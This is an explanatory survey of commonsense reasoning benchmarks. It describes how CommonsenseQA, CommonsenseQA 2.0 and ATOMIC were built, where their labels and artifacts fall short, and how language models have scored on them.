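# Concept-based and entity-based commonsense reasoning benchmarks: what each tests and how the datasets are built

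## The two kinds of benchmark and how such datasets are made

A commonsense reasoning benchmark is a collection of questions or claims that researchers use to measure how well a computer system, today nearly always a language model, draws the everyday conclusions that people draw without effort. Each item in the collection consists of a question or claim, the answer that the dataset counts as correct (the label) and, in multiple-choice datasets, some wrong options (distractors).

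*COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents a multiple-choice dataset built from everyday concepts. One item is "Where would I not want a fox?" The options include "hen house", "england" and "mountains", and the label is "hen house". To choose it, a person has to know that hens live in hen houses, that foxes kill hens, and that people who keep hens want them alive. This is knowledge about foxes and hen houses in general rather than about a particular fox or hen house.

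The question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) presented in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* The label is "no". To answer it, a person needs to know that Aristotle died in 322 BC and that laptops date from around 1980. The remaining step, that nobody uses a thing invented after their death, is left unstated because it is so obvious.

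Commonsense knowledge is the general knowledge that people pick up about how the world works, and commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from it. Factual knowledge here means knowledge of particular people, places, objects and events. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe, 2020) illustrates the difference with buildings. It is common sense that houses have rooms, but not that the Palace of Versailles has 700 of them, because that fact concerns one building and most people cannot be expected to know it.

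The boundary is blurrier than these examples suggest, because a dataset about general things can still depend on book learning. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) separate common sense from "referenced" knowledge, which people get from lessons and reference works. They found that the two most useful features for distinguishing them were whether a person could acquire the knowledge by their own observation and whether it rests only on mutual belief. By that standard, about 56% of the items they sampled from CommonsenseQA 2.0, a later yes/no dataset, needed referenced knowledge. One of these items is about whether a male seahorse can give birth.

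### Concept-based and entity-based datasets

*CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) sorts existing datasets into two families, and *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) uses the same division. Concept-based datasets concern general kinds of thing or hypothetical situations. They include CommonsenseQA, ATOMIC (if-then rules about everyday events), SocialIQA (social situations) and PIQA (physical tasks). Entity-based datasets concern particular people, places, objects or events, so a model needs facts about them as well as common sense. They include StrategyQA, CREAK (true and false claims), CoLoTa and CommonWhy.

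Behind the division lies a contrast between "lifted" and "grounded" reasoning, two terms from logic. A lifted rule contains variables and holds for whatever one puts in their place. The rule behind the Aristotle question, for instance, is that if person A died before the invention of B, then A never used B:

died(A) < invented(B) ⇒ not used(A, B)

Grounding the rule means replacing A with Aristotle and B with the laptop, looking up the two dates and checking that the condition holds. An example from CommonWhy with more parts uses the lifted rule that a citizen of country C needs no visa for event B if B takes place in country D and D admits citizens of C for short stays without a visa. With the German politician Katarina Barley as the citizen, the 2024 Champions League final as B, Germany as C and the United Kingdom as D, the rule produces a question about why Barley would not need a visa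 to watch that match.

A model can have the visa rule right and still fail the item about Barley because it has her citizenship, the location of the match, or British entry policy wrong. So a wrong answer to an entity-based item has more possible causes than a wrong answer to a well-made concept-based one. It may reflect a missing fact, a missing rule, or a failure to combine them.

Toroghi and colleagues drew this distinction after most of the datasets already existed, and not everyone who built them had it in mind. Geva and colleagues present StrategyQA as a test of implicit multi-step reasoning, in which the question does not state the steps needed to answer it. That aim does not require questions about named individuals, and one of their examples, "Can one spot helium?", mentions none.

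Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *CREAK* that most commonsense datasets dealt with everyday scenarios, and they proposed testing "entity commonsense" instead. Their standard example is the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick. Judging this claim requires knowing that Harry Potter flies a broomstick well and using the commonsense knowledge that someone good at a skill can usually teach it.

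Ilievski and colleagues had used a similar distinction a year earlier for a different purpose. Their first principle for selecting common sense from a large store of facts was "Concepts, not entities", on the grounds that most knowledge about named things is not common sense. This is compatible with an entity-based commonsense dataset, because getting from Aristotle's dates to the answer "no" takes common sense even though knowing the dates does not.

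### Why people write the items, and how

Text is plentiful, but common sense is hard to collect from it because of reporting bias. People seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that how often people write about something reflects how often it happens or how typical it is. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces the bias to a norm of conversation, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and applies the idea to the colours of objects.

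Talmor and colleagues say that questions people write freely differ from questions based on a text partly because of reporting bias. The freely written questions often need knowledge that is trivial for a person but that web pages rarely state. Later work has weakened this argument somewhat. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome certain types of reporting bias. But they note that colour is one simple type of physical common sense. A test also still needs answers that come from people rather than from counts of phrases in text.

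Nearly all the datasets are built in roughly the same steps, starting with a seed that gives the writer something to write about. Geva and colleagues warn against using a long passage as the seed, because writers reuse its wording and make the question easier. A short seed, such as a concept or the title of a Wikipedia page, leaves more to the writer's imagination.

Many seeds come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of a first element, a relation and a second element. For example, ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge with some 32 million triples, contains (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) distinguishes commonsense graphs such as ConceptNet from encyclopedic graphs such as Wikidata, the collaboratively edited companion of Wikipedia. The elements in ConceptNet are mostly loose phrases, whereas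 Wikidata gives each entity its own record, so two people with the same name have separate records. Commonsense graphs suit concept-based datasets, and encyclopedic graphs suit entity-based ones.

Researchers then give the seed and a prompt explaining the task to a crowd worker, someone who does small paid jobs on an online platform, usually Amazon Mechanical Turk. The right answer is often set before the question is written. Talmor and colleagues showed workers the answer and had them write a question to fit it, and Geva and colleagues told each worker whether the answer should be yes or no. In other datasets, the right answer comes from existing text, or the worker who writes a claim also labels it.

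Multiple-choice items also need good distractors, which are hard to find. Talmor and colleagues decided against picking them at random from ConceptNet because surface clues would be enough to eliminate them. Dataset builders take distractors from related parts of a graph, ask workers to invent them, or generate them with a language model.

Other people, or the researchers themselves, then try the items, and the team drops any that are unanswerable, ambiguous or mislabelled. Many teams also use existing models to filter the items. Finally, they split what remains into training data, from which a model may learn, and development and test data for measuring it. If the split is random, the same worker may have written items on both sides, and a model can benefit from learning that worker's habits. Onoe and colleagues therefore used different workers, and different entities, for the two sides.

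### Chance level, artifacts and adversarial filtering

Accuracy should be compared with chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would produce. With n equally likely options, chance level is 1/n, or 20% for five options, 25% for four and 50% for a yes/no question. The number of options varies between benchmarks. Of four widely used benchmarks that Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, PIQA and WinoGrande (a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to) have two options, SocialIQA has three and HellaSwag (discussed below) has four. An accuracy of 60% is halfway from chance to a perfect score when there are five options, but only a fifth of the way when there are two.

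A model can score above chance without common sense if the items contain artifacts, surface patterns that give away the label. The classic demonstration concerns natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentences alone, which crowd workers had written. On SNLI, a large dataset of this type, the classifier reached 67% accuracy, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

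The clues came from shortcuts that workers took when writing quickly. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that was possible but not certain, they often added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. Some habits may have come from the instructions. The sample answer there changed dogs in a field to "animals" that were "outdoors", and both words were disproportionately common in the sentences that followed from their premises. More capable models also benefited from these clues. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three such models, and the best scored 93% on the items that the simple classifier got right and 73% on the rest.

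Adversarial filtering is the main automatic remedy: existing models try the items, and the builders remove or replace what the models find easy. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG*, a dataset in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a video caption. The right ending is the caption that really came next. For the wrong ones they had a language model generate 1,023 candidates per opening, and then ran a loop over a small working selection of them:

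1. Split the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a group of simple classifiers on the larger part, using only features of style, such as length and common words.
3. In the smaller part, find the easy wrong endings, those that score lower than the real one.
4. Swap two easy endings per opening for unused candidates with higher scores.
5. Start again with a new split.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then read the remaining endings and removed gibberish and false endings that were too plausible.

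Other versions of the method filter whole items. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) developed further, removes items with detectable artifacts from a finished collection, so it needs no surplus of generated endings. Geva and colleagues rejected questions that their models answered too easily while the dataset was still being written.

Some criticisms of filtering are well founded. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mainly under the other two labels, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Onoe and colleagues did not filter CREAK because filtering biases a dataset against the models that exist at the time. The protection can also be brief. Talmor and colleagues reported that models had reached human level on SWAG in the year it appeared.

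*HellaSwag* (2019), the successor to SWAG, used the same procedure with stronger models, but a later study found a problem with its items. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the items' openings or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. That figure overstates the problem because it includes predictions that were wrong both times. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, accuracy fell from 62% with the openings to about 47% without them, which is still nearly twice chance level on a task that should be impossible without the opening. The most likely reason is the poor quality of the distractors, which came from a 2018 language model and include, for example, a recommendation to cover a car seat in "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

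### Fine-tuning and prompting

Researchers test language models on these datasets in two main ways, and the results are not directly comparable. Both start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large body of general text. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on the dataset's own training items, which shifts its parameters towards whatever predicts the labels. In prompting, they leave the parameters unchanged and give the model the item as text. A zero-shot prompt contains only the item and perhaps an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. CommonsenseQA and CREAK fine-tuned models for their first tests, while CoLoTa prompted models with either no examples or two.

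A model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled items can learn a dataset's artifacts along with its subject. Prompting shows the model a handful of items at most, which removes this source of misleading scores but not others. Chizhov and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on HellaSwag, but the models could still often pick the right ending because the other endings were badly written.

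## CommonsenseQA: questions that separate related concepts

HellaSwag's wrong endings were weak because a language model had generated them. CommonsenseQA takes its right answers and most of its distractors from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph. Talmor and colleagues selected groups of concepts that ConceptNet links to the same subject by the same relation, and paid crowd workers to write questions that only one concept in each group would answer.

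### ConceptNet

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999 and collected statements of everyday knowledge from the public. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020) compares it with Cyc, an older, proprietary collection of common sense in formal logic. ConceptNet is free, and it is easier to use with natural text because its entries are ordinary words and phrases.

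*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes the version of ConceptNet used to build CommonsenseQA. One of its triples is (dog, HasA, tail), and others record that a wheel is part of a car and that fishing takes a net. Speer and colleagues count 36 core relations and over 21 million triples, while Talmor and colleagues report 32 million triples. About 18 million of the 21 million came from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that also supplied most of the non-English vocabulary. The everyday knowledge comes largely from Open Mind Common Sense and from online games in which players supply it.

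Speer and colleagues designed ConceptNet around the common meanings of words rather than named entities, but it still contains some names. In CommonsenseQA, "west texas" is the labeled answer to a question about where lizards live, and "iowa" is the labeled answer to one about buying pork chops at a corner shop.

### From the graph to a question

The team first filtered ConceptNet, because most of it was unsuitable. They removed vague relations such as RelatedTo and relations they expected to be easy for models, such as IsA, leaving 22 relations. They also removed triples in which either concept was longer than four words or not in English, and triples whose two concepts had almost the same spelling. This left 236,208 triples, each with a question concept q, a relation r and an answer concept a.

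Next they grouped triples that had the same question concept and the same relation but different answer concepts:

{(q, r, a₁), (q, r, a₂), (q, r, a₃)}

In the paper's example, q is "river", r is AtLocation, and the three answer concepts are "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Workers wrote questions for roughly one in eight of the about 43,000 such groups.

A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a question concept and three answer concepts, and wrote three questions. Each question had to contain the question concept and have a different answer concept as its only correct answer. For the question concept "river", the question with the answer "waterfall" asks where someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The question for "bridge" is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The question for "valley" asks where a person is if they are crossing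 the river with wet feet and a dry body.

The valley question can be answered only by elimination. A bridge would have kept the person's feet dry and a waterfall would have soaked the rest of them, which leaves "valley". Few people would give that answer without seeing the options. Under this method, the correct label is the best answer in a short list, so it may not be a good answer to the question.

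The team told workers to avoid words with a strong tie to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door". Each question then got two more distractors, for five options in all. One was another ConceptNet concept with the same relation to the question concept, and the worker made up the other.

The first version of the dataset did not have these extra distractors. It had 9,500 questions with three options each, and TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, the results page run by the dataset's creators, lists it as discontinued. For that version, the team also searched Google for each question paired with each possible answer. They dropped the question if the right answer appeared in its search results much more often than the distractors did in theirs. People scored 95.3% on the three-option version and 88.9% on the five-option version. Adding options should lower scores somewhat, but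 the drop may also mean that some of the added distractors are defensible answers.

A separate group of workers checked the questions. Two of them tried each one, either choosing an answer or marking the question as unanswerable, and the team kept it if at least one chose the answer labeled correct. This removed 15% of the questions. The team also accepted only writers whose questions passed at least 75% of the time. Of the 16,242 questions written, 12,247 remained. The dataset cost about $4,000, or $0.33 per remaining question.

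CommonsenseQA kept a question even if one of its two checkers got it wrong, which was lenient. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate each option separately. In 22.4% of 125 sampled items, the highest-rated option was not the labelled answer. *VarBench* (2024) lists as faulty an item that asks what someone must do before they shop, where "get money" is the labelled answer and "bring cash" is a distractor.

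### Why a shared relation makes the distractors hard

A model can often answer correctly without understanding the question by choosing the option most closely associated with the question's main word. This would work for a river question if the options were "waterfall", "keyboard" and "divorce". But "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" are all related to "river" in the same way, so the model has to use the rest of the question, such as the upright cup or the wet feet.

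Talmor and colleagues tested this by replacing the real distractors with random concepts from ConceptNet. The accuracy of BERT-large, a language model Google released in 2018, rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. They also tested a much simpler method that had no training on the dataset. It represented words as vectors (lists of numbers in which related words have similar values) and chose the option whose vector was closest to the question's. Its accuracy also rose, from 29.1% to 54.0%.

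Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, counted how often each of the five options occurred together with the question concept in a million Wikipedia documents. The right answer occurred with the concept most often in 18.2% of the questions, slightly below the chance level of 20%, so plain word association doesn't help to answer them.

Because each group has three questions, each of the three answer concepts is the correct answer once and a distractor twice, so a model gains little from learning that some of them tend to be right. The two added distractors are not balanced in this way. TAU NLP warns that a system with access to ConceptNet may be able to rule out the distractor that the worker made up, which would leave four options and raise chance level to 25%.

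### What the questions ask about

AtLocation is the relation behind the group in nearly half of the questions. Causes accounts for a little under a fifth, and CapableOf and Antonym for less than a tenth each. These shares describe the seeds better than the questions, because the writers did not see the relation and often asked about something else. "What do audiences clap for?" came from a group of locations but is about social convention. One question from the Antonym relation asks how an airline might make up for a very bad flight, and the labeled answer is "first class".

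The team labelled 100 questions with the kinds of knowledge a person would use to answer them, often more than one per question. Knowledge of which things are found near each other appeared in 41% of the questions, cause and effect in 23%, the parts of things in 23%, purposes in 18% and social conventions in 15%. So the dataset leans heavily towards spatial knowledge, even though some writers departed from the relation used to select the concepts.

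The questions vary widely in wording. Only 44% begin with a question word such as "where" or "what". About 7% use "if" to set up a hypothetical situation, and about 5% use a first name to tell a small story, as in "Where was Simon when he heard the lawn mower?" Questions like this still belong in a concept-based dataset because a reader needs no facts about the named person to answer them.

### First results

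The first test results, from 2018 and 2019, are now mainly of historical interest. BERT-large, fine-tuned on the dataset, scored highest at 55.9%. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 45.5%, and none of the older neural networks scored above about 34%. One of these, BiDAF++, scored only 32.0% even with 100 snippets of Google search results for each answer. Reporting bias may explain why the search results helped so little.

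People scored 88.9% on CommonsenseQA. To measure this, the team collected five answers to each of 100 random questions from workers who had not written any of the questions, then scored the majority answer. With so few questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which makes any claim that a model has reached human level less certain. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (2021) made that claim for a system that scored 89.4%. In *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues tested ten more recent models without fine-tuning, and these averaged about 78%.

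The team also trained BERT-large on increasing amounts of data to see how much additional questions would improve its accuracy. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that 100,000 questions would bring it to about 75%, still well below human accuracy.

### Why the random split was harder

CommonsenseQA's questions were divided in two ways, each with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. The random split could put questions about the same concept in different sets, while the question concept split kept all the questions about a concept, such as rivers, in one set. BERT-large scored 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the question concept split, and GPT scored 45.5% and 55.5%. Both models did worse on the random split, although it would be expected to be easier because the model has already seen questions about the same concepts.

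Talmor and colleagues suggest that memorisation explains this. If the training data contains the waterfall question and the test data contains the bridge question, a model that has learned to connect "river" with "waterfall" can be misled by "waterfall", which is a distractor in the bridge question. When all the river questions are in the test data, the model has not learned this connection from the training questions.

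They offer this only as a hypothesis, but their other results support it. The methods that had no training on CommonsenseQA scored about the same on both splits. The simple vector method, for example, scored 29.1% on the random split and 30.3% on the question concept split. If the question concept split had easier test questions, these methods should have scored higher on it too. The team made the random split the main one because it was harder.

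The random split does help models in another way, because the same people wrote the training and test questions. Of the 122 writers, 10 wrote more than 85% of the dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, investigated whether models pick up the habits of such writers. They trained BERT-base, a smaller relative of BERT-large, to identify who wrote a question. It identified the five most productive writers well, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. F1 combines the share of a writer's questions that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

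They then tested the model on one prolific writer's questions after training it on everyone else's. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy fell for two of the five writers and rose for three. This was inconclusive because some people write easier questions. So they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's questions into the training data while keeping its size constant. This should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. Part of the 55.9% therefore probably reflects familiarity with a few people's way of writing questions.

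### Where BERT-large went wrong

Talmor and colleagues categorized 100 development questions by what made them easy or hard for BERT-large. A question could belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of sample | BERT-large accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface clues to the answer | 35% | 77.7% | "How might a automobile get off a freeway?" Label: exit ramp. Distractor: driveway. |
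| Negation or antonyms | 7% | 42.8% | "Where might the stapler be if I cannot find it?" Label: desk drawer. Distractor: desktop. |
| Factoid knowledge | 13% | 38.4% | "How many hours are in a day?" Label: twenty four. Distractor: week. |
| Bad granularity | 31% | 35.4% | "Where is a well used toy car likely to be found?" Label: child's room. Distractor: own home. |
| Several conditions at once | 23% | 23.8% | "What can you use to store a book while traveling?" Label: suitcase. Distractor: library of congress. |

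The model did best where a word in the question pointed to the answer. Writers were told to avoid such clues but found this hard, and over a third of the sample had them, so the overall score somewhat overstates the model's ability.

BERT-large did worst on questions with several conditions, where it tended to choose options that met one condition but not the other. For example, the Library of Congress is a wrong answer to a question about storing books on a trip, because it stores books but can't be taken along. The dataset is designed to expose this type of mistake.

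Low accuracy is harder to interpret on the "bad granularity" questions, where the right answer is more specific than one of the distractors. A toy car in a child's room is usually also in the child's own home, so the distractor "own home" is true as well. It is reasonable to expect people to prefer the more precise answer, but a model that chooses the broader one does not necessarily lack common sense.

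The factoid questions depend on facts that people learn, such as the number of hours in a day, so even a concept-based dataset requires some factual knowledge. These percentages come from small samples. The 38.4% for factoid questions is 5 right answers out of 13, and the 42.8% for negation and antonyms is 3 out of 7.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0

The successor, *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), drops multiple choice and groups of related concepts. Instead, workers play a game against a model. The player is given a topic from ConceptNet, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of", as prompts for writing a yes/no question or a claim. One player wrote that a playing card can cut soft cheese. The model answers, and the player marks the answer right or wrong.

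A player earns five points for writing a question that fools the model, and four more for each prompt used. Other players then check the question. Its writer loses three points if it is thrown out, and two if the final answer differs from the writer's, so nobody can gain by wrongly claiming to have beaten the model.

The opponent was RoBERTa-large, a refined version of BERT. The team retrained it five times on the players' questions so that players could not keep exploiting one weakness. The game discourages people from writing easy questions, whereas adversarial filtering deletes them afterward. The questions became harder for other models as well as RoBERTa. On questions from successive stages of the game, the accuracy of the strongest models in the later tests fell from 74% to 66%.

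Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the team kept 14,343 of them, about one in ten. Each question still cost only $0.17, half as much as in the first dataset. The best model, UNICORN, had already been trained on several other commonsense datasets and scored 70.2% after fine-tuning. GPT-3, with five solved examples in its prompt, scored 52.9%, barely above chance. People scored 94.1% by majority vote.

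The team also wrote contrast sets for 60 of the questions. Each set contains nearly identical items that test whether a model responds to the change that matters. For example, one variant of the false claim that a bird has three wings is that a bird has wings. UNICORN got every item right in only 18.3% of the sets, so many of its correct answers did not come from consistent knowledge of the subject.

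Players could beat a model in the game by looking up an obscure fact. To discourage this, the team searched Google for every question and removed 421 that closely matched text on the web, but many factual questions remained. They judged that about a quarter of a sample of 110 questions required little-known facts. With search results, UNICORN's accuracy on such questions rose from 60.8% to 83.3%, which suggests that the model had often lacked a fact rather than common sense.

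## ATOMIC: a graph of if-then rules about everyday events

ATOMIC is a knowledge graph with no questions, distractors or single correct answers, unlike CommonsenseQA, which turns a knowledge graph into questions. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) contains 877,108 triples that link an everyday event to something that probably came before it, follows from it or describes the person who did it. Researchers train a language model on most of the triples, then test whether it can generate similar inferences about events that were not in the training data.

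One triple encodes the rule that if PersonX compliments PersonY, PersonY will want to return the compliment. ConceptNet contains little knowledge of this type. Sap and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of its triples concern causes, motives and similar relations, and they found only a quarter of ATOMIC's events in ConceptNet.

### How the team built the graph

The team began with 24,313 "base events", which are short verb phrases that occur often in ordinary text. The phrases came from stories, blogs, Google Ngrams (counts of phrases in a large collection of books) and Wiktionary idioms.

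The team then made the phrases more general by replacing all words for people with PersonX, PersonY and PersonZ. If a verb rarely occurred with the words that followed it, they replaced those words with a blank, so "drinks dark roast in the morning" became "drinks ___ in the morning". If a phrase mentioned several people, three crowd workers decided which mentions referred to the same person, and the team kept the readings that at least two of them accepted. This matters because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" suggests an accident, while "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" suggests an assault.

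ATOMIC is concept-based because it replaces names with variables. Someone who reads that PersonX paid PersonY a compliment can't look up facts about either person and can rely only on how people usually behave. A triple resembles the lifted rule behind the Aristotle question, since any two people can take the places of PersonX and PersonY. Unlike that rule, a triple can have exceptions, since a compliment sometimes annoys the person who gets it.

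Next, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered questions about each event in their own words. Up to three workers answered for each of nine relations, and each worker could give up to four answers. Sap and colleagues chose free text because a long list of categories would have taken workers time to learn and could not have covered everything they might want to write. Some relations do not apply to every event, so workers first decided whether those were relevant.

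This procedure takes events from text but inferences from people, which avoids much of the reporting bias. It also left some odd events in the graph. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning* gives the example "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain", which breaks off before its object. A worker still suggested that PersonX wanted "to have an advantage" and that other people would be annoyed. The dataset's creators also warn in the card that some events are violent or otherwise objectionable. They kept these so that models could learn the consequences, and removed only a few badly outdated ones.

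### The nine relations

Relations that begin with "x" concern PersonX, who performs the action. Those that begin with "o" concern other people, including people the event does not mention. For example, when PersonX calls the police, the "others" are the people who want to send officers. The table shows all nine relations for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Sap and colleagues use this event to illustrate seven of them, and *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) gives answers for xNeed and xEffect.

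| Relation | Question | Answer for the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did PersonX do it? | to be nice |
| xNeed | What did PersonX need to do first? | think of something nice to say |
| xAttr | What is PersonX like? | caring |
| xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | good |
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | chat with PersonY |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX as a result? | feels good |
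| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | flattered |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | compliment PersonX back |
| oEffect | What happens to others as a result? | smile |

An intent comes before the event, while a want comes after it. Wants are also voluntary, unlike effects. For example, PersonY chooses to return the compliment but may smile without deciding to. The line between xReact and xEffect is less clear, since "feels good" could belong to either. The difference is clearer when PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, where one effect on PersonX is that PersonY says thank you.

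About 59% of the triples concern other events (the xNeed, want and effect relations), 24% concern mental states (the xIntent and reaction relations) and 16% describe PersonX. The later dataset SocialIQA consists of multiple-choice questions based on ATOMIC's events.

### Why there is no single label

ATOMIC keeps all the workers' answers, about 36 triples per event on average, and treats them as a sample of what is likely, because a question about an event can have several sensible answers. If PersonX drinks coffee, PersonX may have brewed it or bought it, and marking either answer wrong would be arbitrary. He, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, give the example of an invitation, which a person may plausibly accept or reject.

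To check quality, the team showed the answers for 100 events to other workers, who judged 86.2% of them valid. The figure was highest for PersonX's feelings (95%) and lowest for descriptions of PersonX (78%), perhaps because people disagree about what one action reveals about someone's character. The 14% judged invalid therefore probably includes differences of opinion as well as mistakes. In a different test, reported in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), workers accepted 88.5% of a random sample of triples as at least sometimes true.

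ATOMIC contains only a sample of likely answers, so the absence of an answer is not evidence that it is wrong. He et al. found that an enlarged version of the graph included the rule that someone who gets the flu wants to get hydrated, but not the same rule for someone who gets a cold. Such gaps complicate any attempt to score a model against ATOMIC.

### Testing a model by what it writes

In the test, a model receives an event phrase e and a relation c, and generates a short text t:

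t = f(e, c)

Sap and colleagues used 80% of the events for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They put events that began with the same two content words in the same set, so a model could not do well by memorizing a near copy of a test event.

The models were neural networks with an encoder that turned the event into a list of numbers and a decoder that wrote a phrase from those numbers. The simplest system trained a separate encoder and decoder for each of the nine relations. The others shared encoders within groups of relations, such as all the voluntary ones. For "PersonX bakes bread", one model predicted that PersonX first needed to go to the store, mix ingredients and turn on the oven.

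The automatic score was BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a generated text shares with texts written by people. The models averaged between 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Word overlap is a poor measure of common sense in phrases this short. One of the workers' answers for the bread event was "prepare the dough", which shares no words with "mix ingredients". A wrong answer can also score well. If a worker wrote "to be nice" and a model wrote "to be mean", two of the three words would match.

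In practice, BLEU scores and human judgments of ATOMIC models have disagreed. Of Sap and colleagues' four models, the one with nine separate encoders had the highest average BLEU score but the lowest score from human judges. The mismatch was even clearer when Hwang and colleagues later trained two larger models on ATOMIC. The models' BLEU scores were close, at 29.6 and 32.4, but workers accepted 64% of one model's answers and 83% of the other's.

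Sap and colleagues expected problems with BLEU and also used human judges. For each of 100 test events, each model gave its ten most likely answers for every relation, and five workers selected the valid ones. The average share of valid answers is the model's precision at 10. The four models scored between 45.3% and 47.9%, compared with 86.2% for human-written answers.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had to produce ten answers even when only a few good ones existed, whereas a worker could stop after one. The problem is worst when an event affects nobody else and the right answer is "none". Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, point out that a model can give this answer only once, so its other nine answers count as wrong. This helps explain why the models scored 23% to 26% for effects on others but 64% to 72% for PersonX's feelings.

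Human judgment is still the better measure, but it is slow and has to be repeated for every new model. Multiple-choice datasets don't need human judges because a program can compare the chosen option with the label. CommonWhy requires free-text explanations, so it has the same problem as ATOMIC.

### COMET and ATOMIC 2020

The first models learned mainly from ATOMIC itself. To build COMET (short for "commonsense transformers"), Bosselut and colleagues started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which was already pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it on ATOMIC's triples to complete a triple from its event and relation. COMET's precision at 10 was 56.5%, nearly nine points above the best earlier model. A version with the same design but no pretraining scored 49.5%, so most of the improvement came from pretraining.

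When COMET gave only its most likely answer, workers judged 77.5% of the answers valid. This put COMET 9 points behind people, compared with about 30 points when it gave ten answers. Results also varied widely by relation, with 92% of single answers valid for PersonX's feelings but only 53% for effects on PersonX. One likely reason is that a few common feelings, such as "happy", suit many events, while effects depend more on the details.

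More than 90% of the phrases COMET generated had already appeared as answers in its training data. It succeeded mainly at matching familiar phrases to new events. This is still a form of generalization, since many events can make someone happy or leave them wanting to go home.

Hwang and colleagues expanded the graph into ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Nine of the relations are the original social ones, seven concern physical things, and seven concern how events are connected. The team took 172,000 of the triples from ConceptNet after removing most of its dictionary-like knowledge, such as synonyms and IsA relations, because language models could already supply it.

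The two largest additions are ObjectUse and HinderedBy. ObjectUse covers ordinary and unusual uses of objects, such as using a popcorn bucket to hold popcorn or as a hat. HinderedBy records what might prevent an event, such as an allergy that stops someone from adopting a cat. These triples state some of the exceptions to ATOMIC's rules.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether larger language models made such a graph unnecessary. They compared GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, with BART, which they had fine-tuned on ATOMIC 2020. Each model gave one answer to each of 5,000 test prompts. Workers accepted 84.5% of BART's answers and 73.0% of GPT-3's, although GPT-3 had over 400 times as many parameters. But BART was trained on far more examples of the task, so the result does not show that GPT-3 contained less knowledge about everyday life.

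It is also unclear what fine-tuning on ATOMIC teaches a model. For the HinderedBy relation, workers accepted 1.3% of the answers from GPT2-XL, which had no training on the graph, and 85% of those from the fine-tuned BART. The test events were not in the training data, so BART must already have contained some information about them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly give a model a way to express knowledge it got from text. If so, a low score without fine-tuning may show only that the model misinterpreted the prompt.

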